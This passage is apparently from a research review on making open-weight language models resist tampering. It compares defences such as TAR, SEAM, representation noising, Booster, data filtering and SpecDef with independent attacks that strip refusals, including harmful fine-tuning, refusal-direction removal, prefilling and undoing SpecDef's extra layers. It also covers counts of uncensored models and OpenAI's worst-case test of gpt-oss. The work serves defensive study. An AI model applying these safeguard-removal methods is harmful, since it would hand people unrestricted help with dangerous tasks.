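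The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the version trained with TAR complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests according to the results table (61.7% in the text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. Its success is therefore mainly evidence that a developer can make knowledge harder to recover, and poor evidence that a refusal can survive in a model that still has the knowledge to answer.

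### Making harmful training damage the model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) used the term "self-destructing" more literally than Henderson and colleagues had. Their method, SEAM, is meant to adjust the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities, leaving an attacker with either a model that refuses or one that is useless.

Let gₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM adds the cosine of the angle between them to the training loss:

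L_sd = cos(gₐ, g_b) = (gₐ · g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Tamper-resistant training lowers the cosine. A step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by −ηgₐ, which changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about −η(gₐ · g_b). Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. If the cosine is 0.6, a harmful step lowers the ordinary loss by about 0.06, so the attacker's model also gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. If the cosine is −0.6, the same step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.06, and further steps keep raising it as long as the gradients stay opposed.

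The full objective has two more terms:

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd,

where α and β set the balance. L_ul rewards the model for being bad at predicting harmful answers. An attacker then needs more steps, which gives the damage time to build up. L_up trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests, and it keeps L_ul from wrecking the model during training. When the researchers left out L_up, the model scored close to guessing on general tests. When they left out L_sd, attacks no longer harmed its general abilities, so the opposed gradients do seem to cause the collapse.

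SEAM estimates how to change the weights to lower the cosine by computing the gradients again at slightly shifted weights. Calculating this directly would require the second derivatives of the loss, which form a table of n² numbers for a model with n weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for 7 billion weights.

#### What SEAM achieved

Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama 2's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks about as well as before. It wrongly refused 16% of safe requests, compared with 24% for the original. Fine-tuning on harmless requests that sound sensitive can weaken a model's refusals in general. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of these, the SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe requests, while the original model refused 90%.

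The attacks used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps, with step sizes that varied tenfold. In the version below, SEAM's training covered seven categories of harm, and the attacker used seven others. The harm score is the average rating from a classifier.

| Attack step size, relative to the weakest | Original model, harm score | SEAM, harm score | SEAM, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
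| 2.5 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Stronger attacks damaged the model more without making it harmful. Elsewhere in the study, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harm score is above 10% and its general score is above 30%. By that standard, the gentlest attack (first row) narrowly succeeded. An attacker who ruins one copy can start again from the original download with smaller steps.

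An attacker might also mix in ordinary data to preserve the model's abilities during harmful training. The researchers tried some attacks of this kind and report that SEAM resisted them. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the harm score reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model, and general ability was unaffected. They leave open whether SEAM would withstand attacks designed to get around it, and they didn't test very large models.

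TAR and SEAM both train models to resist attackers who supply harmful answers for the model to imitate. Their tests did not include a different kind of attack, reinforcement learning that rewards harmful replies, which removed refusals from 15 models in Microsoft's experiments.

### Scrambling representations and slowing the first step

Representation noising also aims to make harmful skills hard to relearn, but it simulates no attack. A model can be bad at producing harmful text while its activations still contain the information needed to produce it, and fine-tuning can then recover the skill quickly. Rosati and colleagues therefore minimize

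L = L_stability + αL_noise − βL_ascent.

L_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which protects general ability. L_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it scrambles those activations at every layer. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes this as a change of goal, from keeping the model's visible output safe to removing the information an attacker would want to recover.

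In the inventors' test, fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised Llama 2's harm score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the step size. With representation noising, the score reached only 0.12 or 0.13, and the inventors report no loss of general ability. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, and the model's score rose to between 0.74 and 0.76 after the attack. The protection from representation noising depends on the attacker's data resembling the defender's. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a model with representation noising complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

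Booster, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, aims to preserve refusals. It simulates a single harmful step and penalizes the model for how much that step would help an attacker:

f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ − α∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖)].

Here f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers, α is the length of the simulated step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If h is 4.0 and one harmful step would lower it to 3.2, the bracket equals 0.8. Training favors weights where the same step would lower h only to, say, 3.9. Booster only reduces the progress made by the first harmful step, whereas TAR trains the model to remain safe after 64 steps. Booster also needs less compute, with three gradient calculations per update.

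Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data, and tested it on datasets that mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task. They report average harm scores up to 17.26% lower than with Vaccine, an earlier defense, and up to 20.08% lower than with representation noising, with about the same accuracy on the customer's task. Someone who has downloaded the weights can attack much harder, and full-strength attacks by Hossain and colleagues overcame Booster and most of the similar defenses they tested.

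### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

All of these methods start with a model that already has the harmful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard, and that developers should instead control what the model learns. The simplest way to do this is to delete documents on the dangerous subject from the pretraining data.

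O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To keep the models from learning about biological weapons, they flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. The stricter filter removed all of these documents. The other filter passed some of them to a small classifier, which let harmless biology back in during the last part of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

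The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject than an unfiltered model but did about as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked the questions without listing answer choices, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the defenses added after pretraining but had no effect on the filtered models.

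Ten thousand steps is many more than the 500 in most of the attacks on TAR, but it's still a modest amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a few thousand steps can run a few thousand more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. The collection of papers they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though how much harder is unknown. The models were also small, had no training as assistants and scored only about 50% on the standard biology test even without filtering, so we can't tell from this experiment how well filtering would protect a much more capable model.

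Other researchers have looked for ways to make filtering stronger or less wasteful:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at the unwanted subject. They used medical papers as a harmless stand-in. For a model with 1 billion weights, catching up with an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.
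- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points to the cost of imprecise filters. One filter caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The alternative is to steer the dangerous knowledge into a particular set of weights during training and delete those weights before release, which can work even if the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples.

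Filtering is already used beyond chat models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had previously tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models.

#### Why a filtered model has no commitment

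A filtered model lacks information, but it doesn't tend to withhold information it receives. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the models did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Someone can therefore supply much of what the filter removed by giving the model a search tool or a textbook chapter. The researchers note that a person who can find the text may not need the model's help to read it. A company that hosts its model could even benefit from this by giving a database of sensitive biology only to users it trusts.

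Another defense, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. It did stop models from using the passage, and it worked well combined with filtering. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage, no combination of defenses worked.

The filtered models were durable because they lacked the relevant knowledge, not because they had learned a commitment to withhold it. They had not been trained to decline requests, so fine-tuning had no refusal to remove. It had to supply the missing facts, which takes far more data than changing whether a model uses facts it already has.

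Filtering training data suits subjects where the harm depends on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Writing abusive text, deceiving a user or agreeing to help with a crime takes no such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering can build durable protection against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted tendencies. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to be honest or to refuse to help with fraud still has to train that behavior into the weights.

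## Independent tests of tamper resistance and a proved limit

Developers test a defence against a limited set of attacks that they choose, while an attacker can keep looking for one that works. Since 2024, other groups have attacked TAR, SEAM and similar defences and found most of them much weaker than the original results suggested.

### Running the inventors' own attacks again

The published claims for representation noising and TAR were the first to fail independent tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the defended models that the methods' inventors had released, mostly using attacks that the inventors said these models could withstand.

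Qi and colleagues retested representation noising with almost no changes to the original test. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the most harmful of the five resulting models scored almost as high on harmfulness as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. The published scores were correctly reported and fell within the range of the five runs, but they were a poor guide to the result of another run.

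TAR had the same problem. The defended model initially scored about 25% on the biology test, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks on it. TAR's inventors had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Over five runs with different random seeds, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR.

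Someone who has downloaded a model can repeat a fine-tuning run and keep the most harmful copy, so an attack that works only some of the time is enough.

Averaging over different attacks can also hide failures. TAR's main result was an average over 28 attack settings, by Qi and colleagues' count. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke TAR even in its developers' own tests. If 26 settings left the score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, which would look like near-total success for the defence.

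Qi and colleagues also found that when attacks on TAR failed, the first few updates were extremely large and seemed to wreck the model before it could learn anything. When they changed the attack to avoid this early instability, it consistently recovered most of the biology score. TAR may therefore have protected the model mainly by making the start of training unstable.

The defences also had not removed the knowledge they were supposed to remove. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on data that TAR was designed to leave alone restored most of its score on the biology test. For representation noising, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. In an earlier release of the TAR model, putting the test questions in a chat format and reading the full answers raised the score from chance to over 45% without any training. A later release fixed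 this but was overcautious about ordinary biology questions.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about tamper resistance, like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know what the rating covers and don't take it to mean that the safe is impossible to open.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), compares inventors' claims about tamper resistance with outside testers' results. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. TAR's inventors seem to have moderated their claim. Qi and colleagues quote a figure of up to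 5,000 steps from a 2024 version of the paper, whereas the published abstract by Tamirisa and colleagues refers to hundreds. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the limit for current techniques even lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

### The same attacks on 21 models

These retests covered two defences in detail. Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to run the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 with an added defence, each released by that defence's inventors.

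They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, 7,560 trials in all. For each pairing, they kept the combination that produced the highest StrongREJECT score without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. This selection rule is close to the definition of durability given at the start.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The table gives the average score over all models for the six attacks that fine-tuned on harmful data.

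| Harmful fine-tuning | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Combined with a jailbreak that sets helpfulness against safety | 0.84 |
| Of all weights | 0.82 |
| With LoRA | 0.81 |
| Combined with a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| In several languages | 0.76 |
| Combined with a set writing style | 0.76 |

Two other attacks fine-tuned on harmless data, which did less damage but still raised harm scores. The ninth attack altered the model's internal representations while it answered, and had a fairly mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

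Differences between the six rows are small, and the choice of attack evidently mattered less than whether the attacker searched for good settings. The search picks the highest of 40 somewhat noisy scores, which tends to overstate the typical result slightly. The capability limit is also imprecise, because the researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the permitted loss is only 4.5. Neither problem is large enough to explain the difference between a score near 0.1 and one near 0.8.

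TAR did best of the five released defences, but the improvement was modest, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama 3. Before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, less than half of the undefended model's score of about 0.45. About 0.08 of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another of the five, CRL, kept the model's ability intact and lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against harmful fine-tuning.

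Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four, including Booster, left the average harm score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on both Qwen3-8B and the assistant version of Llama 3. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro scores fell below 0.10, yet the average harm score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

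The defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. The researchers first tuned each defence's settings against this attack, then let the attacker search for new settings against the tuned defence. Booster's large improvement on Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.07, came from this test. On the Llama 3 base model, the same procedure lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama 3 assistant. An attack this weak resembles what might happen to a company whose customer data contains a few harmful examples, but it poorly represents a deliberate attempt to remove refusals by someone who has the weights.

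Larger models were no safer in a preliminary check. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, the best attack scored 0.86 on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model and 0.81 on the 8-billion-weight one. On Llama 3, it scored 0.93 at 70 billion weights and 0.83 at 8 billion. These models had no added defence, so the check shows only that ordinary refusals remain easy to remove at these sizes.

TamperBench also found no consistent effect of post-training on tamper resistance. Qwen3 assistants usually ended up less harmful than their base models after the same attacks, while Llama 3 assistants ended up slightly more harmful than theirs. The Llama assistants got higher StrongREJECT scores because they gave better answers, not because they refused less often. Making a model more useful may therefore also make its harmful answers more useful once someone has removed its refusals.

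### Tampering without training

TAR and SEAM are meant to withstand fine-tuning, but an attacker who has the weights can use other methods. Kuo and colleagues tried two that need no training. One edits the weights to remove the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's activations on which many refusals depend. The other, called prefilling, starts the model's reply with a few compliant words and lets the model continue.

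The table gives the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that each version of Llama 3.1 8B answered. The last column shows each version's general knowledge before any attack.

| Defence | No tampering | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 47.4% |

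SEAM is designed to damage the model when an attacker fine-tunes it. An edit that involves no fine-tuning does not trigger this damage, and the edited SEAM model still scored 61.5% on MMLU. TAR held up better, but again the defended model had lost a lot of general knowledge before any attack.

To get the figures for removing the refusal direction, Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they used only one version, chosen on a separate set of requests, the share of requests answered was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. So one edit was enough to break SEAM on this benchmark, while TAR barely changed until the attacker could try many edits. Kuo and colleagues trained both defences themselves on the dataset that TAR's inventors had used, so SEAM might do better with its original data.

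TAR's apparent strength varies across tests. For the full search, the study's tables give 62% in one place and 68% in another on AdvBench, and 33% and 77% on HarmBench. The rate was 83% in a separate BeaverTails experiment with a different setup.

That experiment tested a repair that Kuo and colleagues call abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART works like TAR but simulates a different attacker. In each round, training removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, measures how well the edited copy predicts harmful answers, and changes the original weights so that the edited copy predicts them less well.

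| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the edit it simulated but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, although the model still answered more than 40% of harmful requests after either attack. On a small Gemma model, ART alone reduced harmful answers after the edit from 93% to 49%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Training against a simulated attack protects mainly against that attack, and developers can't simulate attacks that nobody has thought of.

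*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper from a separate group, reported similar results on other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and a model trained for safety from pretraining onward. Harmful answers increased substantially when the testers either removed refusals from the models' internal representations or combined hostile standing instructions with a prefilled reply. The second method uses only text and doesn't change the weights, so defences against fine-tuning didn't fully protect these models even from prompting by someone running a private copy.

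### Slowing an attacker down

These tests cover particular defences, and a better one might still succeed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked what a whole class of defences could achieve. They treat tamper resistance as a matter of speed, so a defence works if it makes harmful fine-tuning take more steps than the attacker can run.

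The number of steps depends partly on the *curvature* of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Let L be the greatest curvature in any direction. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the attacker wants to bring both to 0. If the loss is ½(x² + y²), L is 1, and a single step of size 1 reaches the goal. If the loss is ½(x² + 100y²), L is 100. Each step of size η multiplies y by 1 − 100η, so any step size above 0.02 makes y grow. At a step size of 0.01, y reaches 0 in one step, but x shrinks by only 1% per step and needs 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. High curvature in one direction forces the attacker to take small steps, which slow progress in directions with less curvature.

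There are faster methods than this one. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the number of steps k that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1,

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θ* for the weights the attacker wants and ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ for the distance between them. If 2‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε is 10,000, the formula gives these results:

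| Curvature L | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 |

Making the curvature 100 times greater requires about 10 times as many steps, because L is under the square root. Real fine-tuning losses aren't convex, and for ordinary gradient descent on non-convex losses, the paper's bound grows with L², so 100 times the curvature multiplies it by 10,000. Both bounds describe worst cases, so a particular attack may need fewer steps.

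A defender could also try to lengthen the attacker's training by placing the weights far from where the attacker wants them or in a region that training can't escape. Rosati and colleagues consider both unpromising, because pretrained weights are already close to good weights for most tasks and inescapable regions are rare and hard to find. The remaining option is to use curvature to lengthen training.

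#### Spectral deformation

Their own defence, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises the curvature without changing what the model writes. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these factors in a few matrices by a number α, and inserts an extra layer next to each of those matrices to cancel the effect on the output.

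Suppose one part of a model doubles its input using a weight of 2. SpecDef might replace that weight with two weights, 2,000 and 0.001, whose product is still 2. If a training step then adds 0.001 to the second weight, the product becomes 4, whereas adding 0.001 to the original weight would have made it 2.001. Normal-sized updates therefore wreck the altered model, and the computer's arithmetic can't usefully register much smaller ones.

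Rosati and colleagues first tested ten earlier defences on the biology questions, using five step sizes and up to about 500 steps. Each defence failed for at least some step sizes, with accuracy passing 60%. TAR held for the full run at the smallest step size but lasted only about 66 steps at larger ones, so the number of steps a defence withstands means little unless the step size is also given. At the largest step size, a model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on filtered data lasted longest, for about 126 steps. That is far short of the 10,000 steps in its developers' tests, though the two studies used different attacks.

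With α at 10,000, SpecDef made every run on the biology questions collapse within about ten steps. The model's scores on general tests changed by a point or less even when α was a billion. Optimizers designed for high curvature didn't overcome the defence when α was large enough.

Harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails was harder to stop, and only an α of a million made every run collapse. Too small an α could even help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training as long as they don't destabilize it. At the smallest step size, runs on the unprotected model took 293 steps on average to reach a harm score of 60%. With α at 1,000, runs ended after about 33 steps with an average harm score of 67%, though some of them collapsed.

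#### What an informed attacker can undo

SpecDef's inventors acknowledge an obvious weakness. Someone who recognizes the extra layers can multiply them back into their neighbours, just as 2,000 × 0.001 gives 2 again. A defender might hide the change better, so Rosati and colleagues proved a more general result.

They first show that, under standard assumptions about the data and the other parts of the network, a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. Now let M be the largest singular value in any of a network's n weight matrices. The theorem states that an attacker who adds at most (k − 1)n layers can reduce the largest singular value to

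M^(1/k)

while the model's outputs stay the same. If M is 1,000,000, doubling the number of layers (k = 2) brings it down to 1,000, and tripling the number brings it down to 100. The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, but the defender has to square M to make the attacker double k. The cost of undoing the defence is therefore linear in model size and grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

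The researchers measured this on a model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to all its layers, which roughly doubled its size.

| Defender's multiplier α | Growth in model size needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

At the highest multiplier, the attack needed 9.30 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.63 and took 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7. A good home computer can run that attack on a model this small. A tenfold increase for a model with hundreds of billions of weights would stop most individuals but not a large company or a state.

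### Where the limit applies

The theorem covers defences that slow convergence, meaning progress toward the attacker's goal. Rosati and colleagues say it applies to any method that maximizes the time harmful training takes, but their proof deals only with curvature. Their case against the other two ways of slowing an attacker rests on earlier research. Data filtering, for example, makes training longer because the model has to learn the missing facts, which adding layers doesn't supply.

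The analysis also leaves out attackers who have the resources to train a new model from scratch or to distill the released one, which means training another model to imitate it, because they don't need to undo the defence. It doesn't cover attacks without training either, such as removing the refusal direction, and raising the curvature would not prevent those.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a *safety* setting, where nobody is trying to remove the safeguards, from a *security* setting with a motivated attacker. Qi and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between average users and the worst case. A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still prevent accidents. CRL's modest benefit after harmless fine-tuning is an example, as is Booster's benefit against the weakened attack, which was large on Qwen3-8B.

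SpecDef is poorly suited to the safety setting because it blocks all fine-tuning. A hospital that downloads a protected model can't accidentally remove its refusals, but it can't adapt the model to its own records either. The researchers hope that later versions will block only harmful training. For the security setting, they recommend looking beyond methods that slow training and considering hardware that checks what software is running, or encryption that limits what a user can do with the weights. Both would restrict access to the weights rather than make a commitment trained into them harder to remove.

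## What happens to released models in use

People outside the laboratory also remove trained refusals, and many of them share the results. Once a developer has published a model's weights, one person can alter a copy so that it no longer refuses, then upload it for others to use without doing any training themselves. Researchers can count these uploads, but they can't observe most of the use, which happens on private computers.

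### How many altered models people share

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, describes tests that journalists ran with the AI safety group Alice. The Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's maker told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.

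WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from the same year, reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, listed over 6,000 models whose makers had edited out the refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024. These models were all altered by one method, editing the weights without further training.

Two research groups have tried to count altered models of every kind. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had a language model sort the 17,727 candidates. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues searched more than 700,000 language models on the same site.

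| Source | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The Irish Times | Altered models made with one tool, by its maker's count | over 3,500 |
| WXXI News | Models on Hugging Face altered by one kind of edit | over 6,000 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | All altered models found | 11,598 |

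The figures overlap, so adding them would count many models more than once. They are also hard to reconcile. In the months after the tool appeared in late 2025, Garcia and colleagues found about 338 new original models a month, up from about 89, with a little over half made using the tool. That comes to roughly 800 models made with the tool by early March 2026. The maker's figure of 3,500 is from later in the year and may include copies, which could explain the gap, but it could also be too high.

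The compressed copies matter because they run on ordinary computers and outlast the originals. Three accounts made 52% of them. One of these accounts, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues report that further copies of its models survive elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of altered models as not suitable for all audiences.

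An altered model may still refuse some unsafe requests. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which profiled 8,608 altered models and found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### What the counts can't show about harm

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use these models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, or about 179 million in all. The tenth most popular model had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total, and a typical model has far fewer downloads than the average. One person or program can also download the same model many times.

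Applications give a better idea of what people intend. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications that were built on altered models or recommended them. Using a language model, they classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. They did not check the language model's accuracy against human judgments. Many of the applications may have hardly any users, since together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), an average of about seven each.

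Reports of actual misuse are mostly anecdotal. According to WXXI News, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an altered model to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a refusal-removing tool to someone planning scam calls. Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* describes earlier cases. The security company CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 to hack a financial firm, and a ransomware hacker said he had used Llama to sort through stolen data. These cases show that some criminals use open models, but not how often or whether the models made a difference.

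That difference is what an estimate of harm would need. Suppose N people use altered models, a share s of them attempt something harmful, and the model raises their chance of success from p₀ to p₁. The expected number of additional successes is

N × s × (p₁ − p₀).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has 100,000 users, one in a thousand of them makes an attempt, and access to the model raises their chance of success from 10% to 12%. That means two more successes. If the same people could have got equally good help from a search engine or a jailbroken chatbot, the model adds no successes, however many users it has. We can learn something about the number of users from upload and download counts, but almost nothing about what share of them make an attempt or how much the model raises their chance of success.

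In biology especially, an attacker needs much more than a model's answers. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models with capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. But an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra says it is very hard to test how much a model would help across all these steps.

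People also have legitimate reasons to use models that don't refuse. Security researchers study attacks with them, and a terrorism researcher told NPR that police might use one to simulate a plot.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

Developers of open models have usually reported how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this describes only the released version. They assumed that someone would remove the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss, and before its release in August 2025 they tested what the model could do without them.

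The assumption is reasonable because one person can remove the refusals for everyone. This can also happen soon after release. The tool maker interviewed by the Financial Times said he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes.

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch.

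In biology, the danger came partly from knowledge that the model already had but refused to share. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same, and gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful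 help in creating known threats.

The cybersecurity training changed little. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Training raised its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Their comparison probably overstates this addition, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models. But their training sets were fairly small, they didn't try further pretraining, and OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release.

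The study also gives reason for caution about data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document their filter flagged as dangerous, got much larger effects.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new model with those already available can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If every release scores three points higher than the last, each adds little risk, but the tenth is 30 points above the starting point. They therefore recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

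#### Whether later releases followed

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, have since called this kind of worst-case test under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release. They recommend that developers also simulate direct edits, merging with other models and several other kinds of tampering.

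Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners test the model, then opened broader access through its servers, and released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Staging gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues don't specify whether the evaluations included fine-tuning the model for harm.

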